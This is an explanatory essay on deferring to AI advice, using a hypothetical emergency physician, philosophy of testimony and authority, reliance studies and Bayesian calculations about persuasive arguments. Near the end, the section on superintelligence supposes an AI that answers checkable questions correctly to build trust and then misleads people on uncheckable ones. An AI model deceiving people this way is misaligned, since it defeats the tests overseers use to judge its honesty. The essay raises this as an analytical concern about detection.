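# When to Defer to an AI System's Arguments, and How Time Pressure Limits Deliberation

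## What deferring to an argument means

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgement because it is theirs, without having seen for oneself that it is right. People defer to doctors and pilots, for example. Philosophers working in social epistemology, the study of learning from others, have long asked when a rational person should defer, and economists have studied the question using game theory. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines epistemic deference broadly to include moving one's beliefs towards other people's even when one finds their reasons unpersuasive.

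A language model is an unusual adviser because it can produce a long, detailed argument for every recommendation in seconds, on subjects where it may know more than the person it advises. That person may find no fault in the argument, and may also not have time to check it properly before she has to act.

In a hypothetical case, an emergency physician is treating a patient who came in with a blood clot in the lungs, improved on a blood thinner and is now getting worse. She thinks the blood thinner has failed and favours a stronger drug that dissolves clots. The hospital's AI system, which has the patient's whole record, recommends steroids instead. It has found signs of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, and concludes that the lining of the heart is inflamed. If so, the clot-dissolving drug could make the patient bleed into the sac around the heart.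 The AI's argument has thirty steps. The physician reads what she can, finds nothing wrong, and has about ten minutes to choose between the drugs.

KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a similar real case. A patient with a clot in the lungs improved and then worsened at a Boston hospital. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, while an OpenAI model correctly suggested that a history of lupus had led to inflammation of the heart. The model worked from the records afterwards, as part of a study, so the team never had to decide whether to believe it.

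Suppose the physician gives the steroids. She might be doing any of four things.

She may be taking the system's word for it. In that case, she would have done the same if the screen had shown only the word "steroids". This is deference in the ordinary sense, and the thirty steps don't influence her, except perhaps by making the system look thorough.

Or the argument may have convinced her. She has followed the steps, sees that each one holds, and believes the diagnosis for the reasons the system gave. One way to tell the two states apart is to ask whether her belief would still have support if she learned that the system does no better than chance on such patients. It would only if it rested on reasons she had grasped rather than on trust in the system. Failing to find a flaw is not enough to pass this test, because a tired reader can miss the flaws in almost any argument.

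The doctor may also act on the recommendation without believing it. Suppose she still thinks the system has only a one in five chance of being right. Suppose also that giving the clot-dissolving drug to a patient with an inflamed heart does 100 units of harm, while giving steroids to a patient whose blood thinner has failed loses time and does 20. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the clot-dissolving drug, which she prefers, and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the steroids. So she should give the steroids even though she thinks the system is probably wrong. Philosophers call this accepting a claim without believing it. A hospital rule could require her to act this way, even though it couldn't make her believe the system.

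With ten minutes, she will probably check part of the argument and trust the rest. She opens the old laboratory report to see whether it contains the antibody result, confirms the bleeding risk in a drug reference, and accepts without checking the system's estimate of how often lupus takes this form. Successful spot checks give her good reason to trust the remaining steps if she chose the steps most likely to be wrong, but less reason if she chose only those with a convenient link beside them.

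### Testimony and argument

Philosophers call a speaker's say-so testimony, and they disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two main camps. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. Their opponents object that this would entitle her to believe an anonymous blogger.

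Both positions are hard to apply to the physician on the night shift. She has not tested the system herself, and the hospital's assurance that it performs well is itself testimony. The non-reductionist would let her start from a presumption of trust. But one traditional ground for that presumption, which goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. That ground concerns people, so anyone who wants to extend the presumption to a language model needs a separate argument.

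Some philosophers add that a speaker who tells you something does more than supply evidence. Richard Moran describes the speaker as offering an assurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he and Benjamin McMyler connect this assurance with a right to complain if the claim turns out to be false. It is hard to see what complaint the physician could have against the software. She could complain to the hospital or the vendor, but neither told her anything about this patient.

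An argument, unlike a bare assertion, gives reasons that the hearer can inspect. If she inspects all of them, she doesn't need to rely on the speaker's honesty or competence, because a valid proof is valid even if a liar wrote it. This is the main appeal of having AI systems explain themselves.

The attraction fades as the argument becomes too long or difficult for the reader to check. If the physician can check five of the thirty steps, she takes the other twenty-five on the system's word. If the conclusion needs every one of those twenty-five, and each is 99% likely to be right independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78%. At 95% each, it is about 28%. Real arguments often support a conclusion by more than one route, which helps. Their errors also often share a cause, so these estimates could be too high or too low.

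In the United States, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, said in non-binding guidance of January 2026 that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The system on the night shift would fail for that reason alone, however clear its explanation. The same thirty steps might pass if they were given to a specialist planning next month's treatment.

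### Accuracy, calibration and reliance

An adviser's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, on a given kind of question and against a given standard. In the study behind the lupus case, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of real emergency patients. Physicians then graded its diagnoses and those of two senior physicians without knowing which were which. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, in the results published that year, the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the senior physicians. *Performance evaluation of large language models* reports accuracy of 90.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 77.5% for junior emergency physicians on 154 patients at a Zhejiang University hospital.

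Results vary by task. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki whom physicians had sorted by urgency, and the best of seven models matched the physicians' rating only 61.7% of the time. The physicians' rating was the standard, so a model that disagreed with it was marked wrong even when the model was right. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. Even a current figure would not be enough for the physician, because she needs the system's accuracy on patients like hers, and there may have been very few of them in the study.

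An adviser is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses to which it gives an 80% probability should prove correct. A well-calibrated adviser can still be of little use. If one in five patients like hers has an inflamed heart, a system that answered "20%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help her distinguish one patient from another. Another system might be right nine times in ten but claim certainty every time. Its verdicts would be useful, but its confidence wouldn't help her choose which ones to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) names language models' failure to estimate their own uncertainty reliably as one thing that encourages people to rely on them too much.

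Following an adviser too far, or not far enough, is a matter of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, keep it apart from trust: trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person observably does with its advice, and someone may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. To measure them, most experimenters ask for a first answer, show the AI system's advice and then allow a change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes:

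| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Under-reliance |

If a person and an AI system agree from the start, the outcome does not show whether the person relied on the system. Some researchers still count it as over-reliance when both are wrong and the person keeps their answer, so rates from different studies are not always comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, does not count these cases. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right.

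Which error is worse depends on what the person falls back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the worse failure for community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The emergency physician has no such safe fallback, because if she rejects the system's advice, she gives the clot-dissolving drug, which may kill the patient if the system was right.

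Both terms also judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, her system is right 90% of the time, and she cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. She does best by always following it, but she will then over-rely whenever it is wrong and she had been right. Raees and Papangelis would not call her reliance appropriate, because the definition they favour requires the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice. That is a sensible goal for designers and trainers, but it gives no guidance to someone who must decide without that ability. A low rate of over-reliance is also poor evidence of good judgement, because a person who ignores the system altogether never over-relies.

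### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a piece of evidence should move a belief is a question with an exact answer, provided one can put numbers to it. The answer is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for the claim against four chances for its rival. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

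The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the physician puts the chance of an inflamed heart lining at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and treats a failed blood thinner as the only other possibility. She can use a bedside ultrasound to look for fluid around the heart, which appears in 60% of patients with the inflammation and 10% of those with a failed blood thinner. (The numbers are invented.) If she sees fluid, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. The odds become 6 to 4, and the probability is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%. If she sees none, the ratio is 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44. The odds fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

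The finding was six times as likely under one diagnosis as under the other, but it raised her probability for the first diagnosis to only 60% because she started low. People tend to leave out the starting odds, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how this mistake combines with bias in the AI system's advice. A second finding has its own likelihood ratio, but the physician has to take the first finding into account when she calculates it. If she repeats the ultrasound a minute later and sees the same fluid, she learns almost nothing new.

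An adviser's verdict can go into the same multiplication. Its likelihood ratio is the rate at which the system recommends steroids for patients who need them, divided by the rate for patients who don't. A system that recommended steroids for everyone would have a ratio of 1, so its recommendation would give no evidence about whether a patient needed them, even when it was right.

Pre-test and post-test probabilities are a patient's chances of having a disease before and after a test result is known. Brodeur and colleagues had an early version of o1 estimate them for five primary-care cases, which an earlier study had given to 553 practitioners. The model did about as well as its predecessor GPT-4, except on one heart test, where its estimates were closer to the reference values. It was clearly better than GPT-4 at naming diagnoses, scoring 88.6% against 72.9% on 70 published cases. Five cases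 are few, but they give some reason to doubt that a system that gets better at finding answers gets equally better at estimating how likely they are to be right.

### Shortages of time, information and reasoning ability

The physician may have difficulty because she lacks time, information, or reasoning ability. If she lacks time, another hour would let her read all thirty steps. If she lacks information, the extra hour might not help. For example, if nobody recorded that the patient had joint pain last spring, she has to ask him or run a test. If a step rests on statistics beyond her training, she lacks reasoning ability, and even a week with every fact in hand might not help. The FDA's examples of software that passes its review test assume a professional with "sufficient time and training", and the software in those examples shows which expected data were missing from the record.

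A shortage of time can also leave her short of information and reasoning, because she can't wait for a laboratory result or wake a senior colleague. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, because the user cannot adequately consider anything else. Its definition of automation bias also includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, an error that isn't among the four outcomes in the table.

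An AI system relieves some of these shortages much better than others. In the preprint of the Boston study, which covered 79 cases, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of them at triage, the first sorting of patients on arrival, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. Since it had only the records available at the time, it must have gained that lead by making better use of the same information.

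The AI system could not add to the information, but the physician at the bedside can. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he examines patients and hears the hesitation in their voices, and that the models are poor at these parts of diagnosis. Narang adds that emergency decisions often depend more on immediate management than on naming the disease correctly. So the physician may hold a fact that would overturn step twelve of the argument without recognising that it bears on that step.

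She therefore has to decide whom to believe when she and the system disagree, and whether its judgement should replace hers or only be weighed with it. She also has to decide when to stop thinking, because every minute of checking does the patient some harm. The sooner she has to stop, the more of the thirty steps she accepts without checking.

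## Whether an AI system's judgement should replace one's own

The physician thinks the blood thinner has failed, but the system's diagnosis is an inflamed heart. If she believes the system is the better diagnostician, she could replace her own opinion with its diagnosis. According to what philosophers call the pre-emption view, an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the question. Under the total evidence view, she would instead treat the system's diagnosis as one strong reason and weigh it with what she has seen at the bedside.

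### What makes an adviser an authority

An epistemic authority is an adviser who is in a substantially better position than oneself to reach the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reviews the competing definitions and treats authority as relative to a person, a domain and a time. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. Someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. Jäger also distinguishes being better placed from being believed to be better placed, and a recognised authority meets both conditions. One of his definitions adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help the other person reach her goals.

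In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) adopts that last definition and asks whether an AI system could meet it. Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman on Lange's reading, think an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Others, such as Rico Hauswald, require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and a sufficiently accurate AI system could meet that requirement. Lange sides with Hauswald. He finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject the requirement of belief. This need not persuade an opponent, since parents trust a thermometer over their own sense of how hot a child's forehead is without concluding that the thermometer is an authority.

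*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character, to argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, the paper allows AI systems only weak authority, in certain contexts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) argues that if language models cannot take responsibility, they cannot be authorities.

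Little of this affects what the physician should do. If the system is right far more often than she is about patients like this one, she has the same reason to follow it whether or not it has beliefs. Accountability matters to her indirectly, because a colleague who could lose his licence has a motive to be careful. For software, she needs results from tests of its accuracy instead.

The boundaries of the domain matter more. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann draws them partly by the method used to reach a judgement. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but she is no better at seeing the comet once it is in the night sky. Similarly, the system might be the physician's authority on what the patient's record implies, while she remains the better judge of whether he is struggling to breathe.

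### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority. Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. It can be set out in five steps:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes keep your own answer when you disagree, you will be wrong in more of those cases than the authority would have been.
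4. So you will get the most right answers by always adopting the authority's.
5. So the authority's judgement should replace your own reasons.

Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and the adviser's errors are independent of yours. Over 1,000 questions, you will disagree about 340 times, and the adviser will be right in 270 of those cases and you in 70. If you always follow the adviser, you get 900 right. If you keep your own answer in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random, you gain 14 right answers and lose 54, which leaves you with 860.

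The argument works only if you can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong. With some way to tell, you could do better than 900. Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring except when you are certain that the authority is mistaken. Defenders of pre-emption reply that anyone who can reliably spot such mistakes is the better judge of those questions, so the adviser was never that person's authority on them. The reply is correct, but it makes the conclusion much less useful, because the physician still has to use her own reasons to work out whether the system is her authority on this particular question.

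Even if you would get the most answers right by always giving the adviser's answer, your own reasons can still be useful, because they may justify more confidence in some of those answers than in others.

### Weighing the adviser's verdict with one's own reasons

Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger all defend versions of the total evidence view. Lackey rejects pre-emption in every case, while Jäger and Dormandy accept it in some, such as when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

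One of their objections is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and gave him a different route. The instructor then took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee had good reasons which the instructor had not considered. Even so, Bocheński may have been right to follow, because he didn't know what the instructor knew about the route. To improve on an authority's judgement, you need both a reason the authority lacks and the ability to tell how much that reason matters given everything the authority knows.

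Dormandy objects to pre-emption in cases where you and an authority agree. If you have a good reason for a belief and then learn that an authority holds the same belief, your reason and the authority's word together support it better than the authority's word alone. Yet pre-emption requires you to set your own reason aside.

Defenders of pre-emption answer that this can count the same evidence twice. If a colleague suspects lupus because of the same antibody result the system used to diagnose it, his suspicion adds little to the system's diagnosis. Jäger replies that "the authority believes this because of the antibody result" is a different reason from the antibody result itself, so a person may use both. The two reasons do differ, but they overlap, so the likelihood ratio for the second has to take the first into account, as with the repeated ultrasound.

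Grundmann's more careful argument for pre-emption starts from the fact that new information can make evidence useless without outweighing it. If some widgets look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid the red is. Grundmann thinks that an expert's verdict makes a layperson's own reasons useless in the same way. The expert has already considered those reasons and weighed them better than the layperson could. If the layperson adds them again, she will move away from the expert's judgement, most likely irrationally.

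He limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one equally rational answer. He regards cases that fail these conditions as unusual. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann defends the same view at book length and holds that it still allows laypeople to scrutinize experts rationally.

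The argument for deferring is weakest where it assumes that the expert has weighed the evidence well this time. An expert who is right nine times in ten still makes a mistake one time in ten. If you tend to make different mistakes from the expert, your disagreement is some evidence that the expert has made one here.

### How much a disagreement should matter

That effect can be calculated for the adviser who is right 90% of the time and the person who is right 70% of the time, again assuming two answers that are equally likely at the start and independent errors. The adviser is right and the person wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The person is right and the adviser wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So when they disagree, the adviser is right with probability 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. When they agree, both are right with probability 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.03), or about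 95%.

Your opinion never reverses the adviser's verdict, but it does change how confident you should be. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 3 units, acting on a wrong one loses 17, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. You break even at 85% confidence, so you should act only when you are at least that sure. If you replace your own opinion with the adviser's, you will be 90% sure every time and always act. Over 1,000 decisions, you gain 900 × 3 − 100 × 17 = 1,000 units. If you act only when you and the adviser agree, you act 660 times, are right 630 times, and gain 630 × 3 − 30 × 17 = 1,380 units.

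The emergency physician doesn't have the option of doing nothing. Given the harms assumed earlier, steroids are the better choice whenever the chance of an inflamed heart is above one in six, so a fall from 90% to 79% would not change her decision.

All these figures depend on the errors being independent, which they seldom are. The physician and the system have read the same record, and the system learned from texts by doctors with much the same training as hers. If she saw its recommendation before forming her own opinion, her opinion may be partly based on it. The table keeps the two accuracy rates fixed and varies how often the physician and the system are both wrong.

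| Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | Chance the adviser is right when you disagree | Chance you are both right when you agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 30 (independent errors) | 79% | 95% |
| 60 | 86% | 92% |
| 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% |

As the errors overlap more, disagreement gives you less reason to doubt the adviser, and agreement gives you less reason to trust it. With 60 shared errors, the probability that the adviser is right already passes the 85% threshold even when you disagree. With 75, your opinion adds no information, because you give the same answer as the adviser three times in four whether the adviser is right or wrong. The pre-emption view is exactly right in that case, and wrong by a calculable amount in the others. A hospital could find out which case applies by recording how often its physicians and its AI system are wrong about the same patients.

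The 70% is an average, however. If you are right 95% of the time on some questions and the adviser is right 90% of the time, you will be right in about 68% of your disagreements on them, assuming your errors are independent. To rely on this, you need evidence that you are right 95% of the time when you feel that sure.

### The expert principle

Formal philosophers express complete deference as a rule about probabilities. Given that the expert's probability for a claim is x, make your own probability x:

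P(claim | the expert's probability is x) = x

When you defer completely to an AI system, you adopt its probability, whatever yours was before. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient's heart is inflamed, and the system's probability is 90%. She moves to 90%, as she would have if she had started at 60%.

The rule presupposes that the expert is well calibrated, and language models are often poorly calibrated. If the system gives a 90% probability of disease but only 70% of such patients have it, she should use 70%. The rule also presupposes that the expert has all her evidence. For cases where it doesn't, the philosopher Adam Elga proposes treating the expert as a "guru", which means adopting the probability it would give if it also had her evidence.

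She must also be certain that the adviser is the expert on this question. If she is only 80% sure, one proposal is to mix the adviser's 90% and her own 20% in that proportion: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Nobody is ever completely certain, so her own opinion would always count, though often very little. An average always lies between the two figures, so mixing could never produce the 95% that came from agreement between a 90% adviser and a 70% one. It suits someone who is unsure which of two opinions to trust, but not someone combining two independent observations.

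Doubt about the expert also helps answer a famous objection to pre-emption, in which a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey argues that if the doctor's judgement has replaced the patient's own reasons, the patient has no reasons left for rejecting the instruction. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that she cannot do this using reasons that the doctor's judgement has already replaced. He argues that she needs reasons from outside medicine, such as the disagreement of other doctors or the physical impossibility of swallowing so many pills.

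Grundmann accepts that laypeople will then have to believe some experts who sound absurd, but he notes that absurd-sounding claims are sometimes true. For example, if a rope lying tight around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

The rope example shows that a strong feeling of absurdity is weak evidence on subjects one doesn't know, but it doesn't justify his rule. A patient can be 99% sure that her doctor is reliable and still be much surer that 4,000 pills an hour would kill her. If the doctor recommends that dose, the advice is strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the doctor. A nurse who sees an AI system recommend a thousand times the usual dose should suspect a mistake in the units, because she knows the usual dose. She has much less reason to reject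 a diagnosis only because it sounds strange.

### Deferring by default

Lange thinks the objections to pre-emption become more serious when the authority is an AI system. Users who know a system is very accurate may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. They also don't see the hesitation or confusion that would alert them to trouble in a human expert. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons she understands. This last worry applies more to image classifiers than to language models, which give many reasons, though those reasons may persuade without being sound.

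He therefore proposes a total evidence view for AI systems. A user should defer by default to a system that she recognises as an authority, and withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. A trial on ordinary emergency patients may have included nobody with both lupus and a blood clot.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors, as when a hospital discovers that its software misreads scanned laboratory reports.
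- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. This could be a specialist in lupus or another AI system, although a second system trained on the same data would probably share many of the first one's errors.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These instructions are sensible for someone with ten minutes, because she can run through them quickly. But they are less of an alternative to pre-emption than Lange suggests. If none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers. None applies in the 90/70 example, since a person who is right 70% of the time is not comparably reliable, so the rule gives her no reason to lower her confidence from 90% to 79%. The exceptions also closely resemble Grundmann's conditions, and in most situations Lange and Grundmann would give the physician the same advice.

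Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. He required sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow systems for reading medical images came closest. A general-purpose model that advises on every kind of patient is much harder to validate in this way because it covers so many domains. But a system that falls short can still provide evidence. If its verdict in favour of a diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 3, it should triple the physician's odds on that diagnosis.

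### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, strongly advocated the formulas, but he also described a case in which nobody should follow one. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You should overrule the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to take into account.

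On a crude version of the pre-emption view, you would have to ignore the leg. On Grundmann's version you wouldn't, because you have evidence that the formula leaves out, and Lange's exception for such evidence gives the same result. The total evidence view needs no exception, because your evidence about the leg outweighs the formula's prediction.

It is harder to know when one is looking at a broken leg. Suppose a nurse finds three days' worth of blood-thinner tablets hidden in the patient's bedside drawer. The record doesn't mention this, and it clearly matters, because tablets he never swallowed cannot have protected him from another clot. Now suppose the physician feels that he doesn't look like someone with lupus. She may have noticed something real that never reached the record, or she may be defending her first opinion.

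Exceptions of this kind can easily do more harm than good. Suppose the system is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000, and 20 of those errors are due to facts like the hidden tablets. A physician who overrules it in exactly those 20 cases raises the number of correct diagnoses from 900 to 920. If she also overrules it for 40 patients it diagnosed correctly, because she mistakenly thinks such a fact applies, the number falls to 880. With two possible diagnoses, overruling the system improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she does so.

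With a language model, unlike with Meehl's formula, the physician can type in that the patient hid his tablets and get a new assessment in seconds. Lange suggests this as one way to bring the user's reasons back in, and it is a practical version of Elga's guru rule. She should enter the fact without her conclusion, because otherwise the system may change its answer merely to match it.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

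The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest claim for deference in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, people should adopt a superintelligence's judgement wherever they can, because the superintelligence is more likely than they are to be right. It would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field, so few factual questions would lie outside its domain and no human authority would be comparably reliable. A person might still know something that it didn't, but she could usually tell it. Whether the principle should extend to moral questions is a separate dispute.

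The principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, but people would have access only to what it told them. It could know the right answer and give a different one. Jäger's requirement that an authority be prepared to help would rule out such a system, however much it knew. Someone also has to establish that its answers are more likely to be true, and asking the system would be circular.

People can establish a track record for an AI system on questions whose answers they can check. Suppose a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions of one kind without a mistake. A system with an error rate of 1% would do this only about 5% of the time, so the error rate on such questions is probably below 1%. The result doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of questions. Some of the most important decisions, such as how to respond to a weapon that nobody has used before, have no precedent,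 so there are no past cases to sample.

People could instead test the system in every field where its answers can be checked, including those its developers did not prepare it for. Good results would support trusting it elsewhere, much as a doctor's record with common diseases gives patients reason to trust her to treat a rare one. This inference holds only if whatever makes the system right on the checkable questions also applies to the others.

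Correct answers to questions people can check may be a reason to trust an AI system on questions they can't, if the system has no motive to mislead. But a system that meant to mislead people about an uncheckable question would have good reason to answer the checkable ones correctly first. An honest system and a deceptive one of equal ability would then pass the same tests, so passing would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not be evidence of honesty. To tell the two apart, people would need other evidence, which they might get by examining the system's internal workings or by asking questions that it wrongly takes to be uncheckable. Without such evidence, they would have only the system's arguments to go on, and a system that is much better than people at finding the truth may also be much better at persuading them.

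## Whether a convincing argument is evidence of truth

The physician has read as many of the thirty steps as she can and found nothing wrong. How much this should raise her confidence in the diagnosis depends on how often she would also find nothing wrong in an argument for an incorrect one. Suppose she finds no flaw in 90% of arguments this long for correct diagnoses and in 60% of those for incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. If she initially gave an inflamed heart a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, her odds become 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. If she found no flaw in only 5% of the arguments for incorrect diagnoses, the ratio would be 18 and the probability 82%.

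So a failure to find flaws is strong evidence only for someone who usually finds them.

### A weak persuader and a strong one

The same calculation applies to being convinced. Suppose two advisers each argue for 10,000 claims, of which 1%, or 100, are true. One is a weak persuader, who convinces you of 50% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The other is a strong persuader, who convinces you of 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones.

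| | Weak persuader | Strong persuader |
|---|---|---|
| True claims you come to believe | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False claims you come to believe | 495 of 9,900 | 5,940 of 9,900 |
| Likelihood ratio of being convinced | 10 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a claim is true if it convinced you | about 9% | about 1.5% |

The strong persuader is better at getting true claims across, but you learn much less from being convinced by it. If an adviser could convince you of anything, the ratio would be exactly 1, and being convinced would be no evidence that the claim was true. You learn more when a strong persuader fails to convince you, because the odds on the claim fall to a quarter of what they were, compared with about half for the weak persuader.

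In this example the advisers argue for every claim, true or false. An adviser that argues only for what it believes also gives you evidence by taking a side. If it takes the right side 90% of the time, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a claim from a 1% probability to 8%. Being convinced by its argument might multiply the odds by another 1.5, raising the probability to 12%, so the argument adds little to the verdict. An adviser assigned to a side, as in a debate between AI systems, provides no evidence by taking it.

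The ratio also depends on the listener. A false one-page proof will rarely convince a mathematician, so her conviction is good evidence that the theorem is true. If the listener can't check the steps, the ratio might be close to 1.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

In the Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how his own reading led him to distrust convincing arguments. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

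He escaped by reading other pseudohistorians. Many were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. This showed Alexander how often false claims about ancient history convinced him. If five incompatible theories all convince you, at least four false theories have convinced you.

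He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, even when he can't answer an argument against it. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with Bayes' rule, which implies that you should keep the probability you started with if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. He applies it mainly to unfamiliar fields where deceptive arguments are common. He thinks most people should apply it far more widely, because a skilled talker could argue them into anything.

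He also thinks it explains why doctors are right to be slow to accept exciting new studies. A critic once complained to him about this slowness, and then complained that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong.

The main objection is that someone who ignores arguments can't learn from the good ones. If she rejects whatever sounds strange, she will keep the false beliefs she grew up with. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds strange to say astrology doesn't work. He also concedes that only people without this learned helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are more likely to follow Velikovsky.

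Someone who distrusts her own judgement of arguments can still respond to results, such as a successful prediction or a clinical trial, which answers part of the objection. Doctors who ignore a clever case for a new drug may prescribe it once several good trials support it. But this kind of correction is slow, and it depends on other people taking the argument seriously enough to run the trials.

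Bayes' rule supports a weaker position than Alexander's refusal to admit even the slightest possibility that the other side is right. If an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, a claim that was 1% likely is still 1% likely. If the claim is that a bridge is about to collapse, that probability is enough to justify sending an engineer.

### Whether to think for oneself

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer questions the standard advice to think controversial issues through for oneself. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. Under credulity, she adopts the view that most experts hold. Under scepticism, she suspends judgement straight away. Under critical thinking, she assesses the arguments herself and gives no weight to who endorses them.

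Suppose the experts agree on an issue and a non-expert thinks it through herself. If she reaches their conclusion, she has gained nothing over simply believing them. If she reaches a different conclusion, she is probably wrong, since they are intelligent, well informed and have spent much longer on the question. If she ends up undecided, she has probably missed a true belief. When the experts disagree, even people with their advantages can't settle the question reliably, so she has little reason to trust her own answer and does better to suspend judgement.

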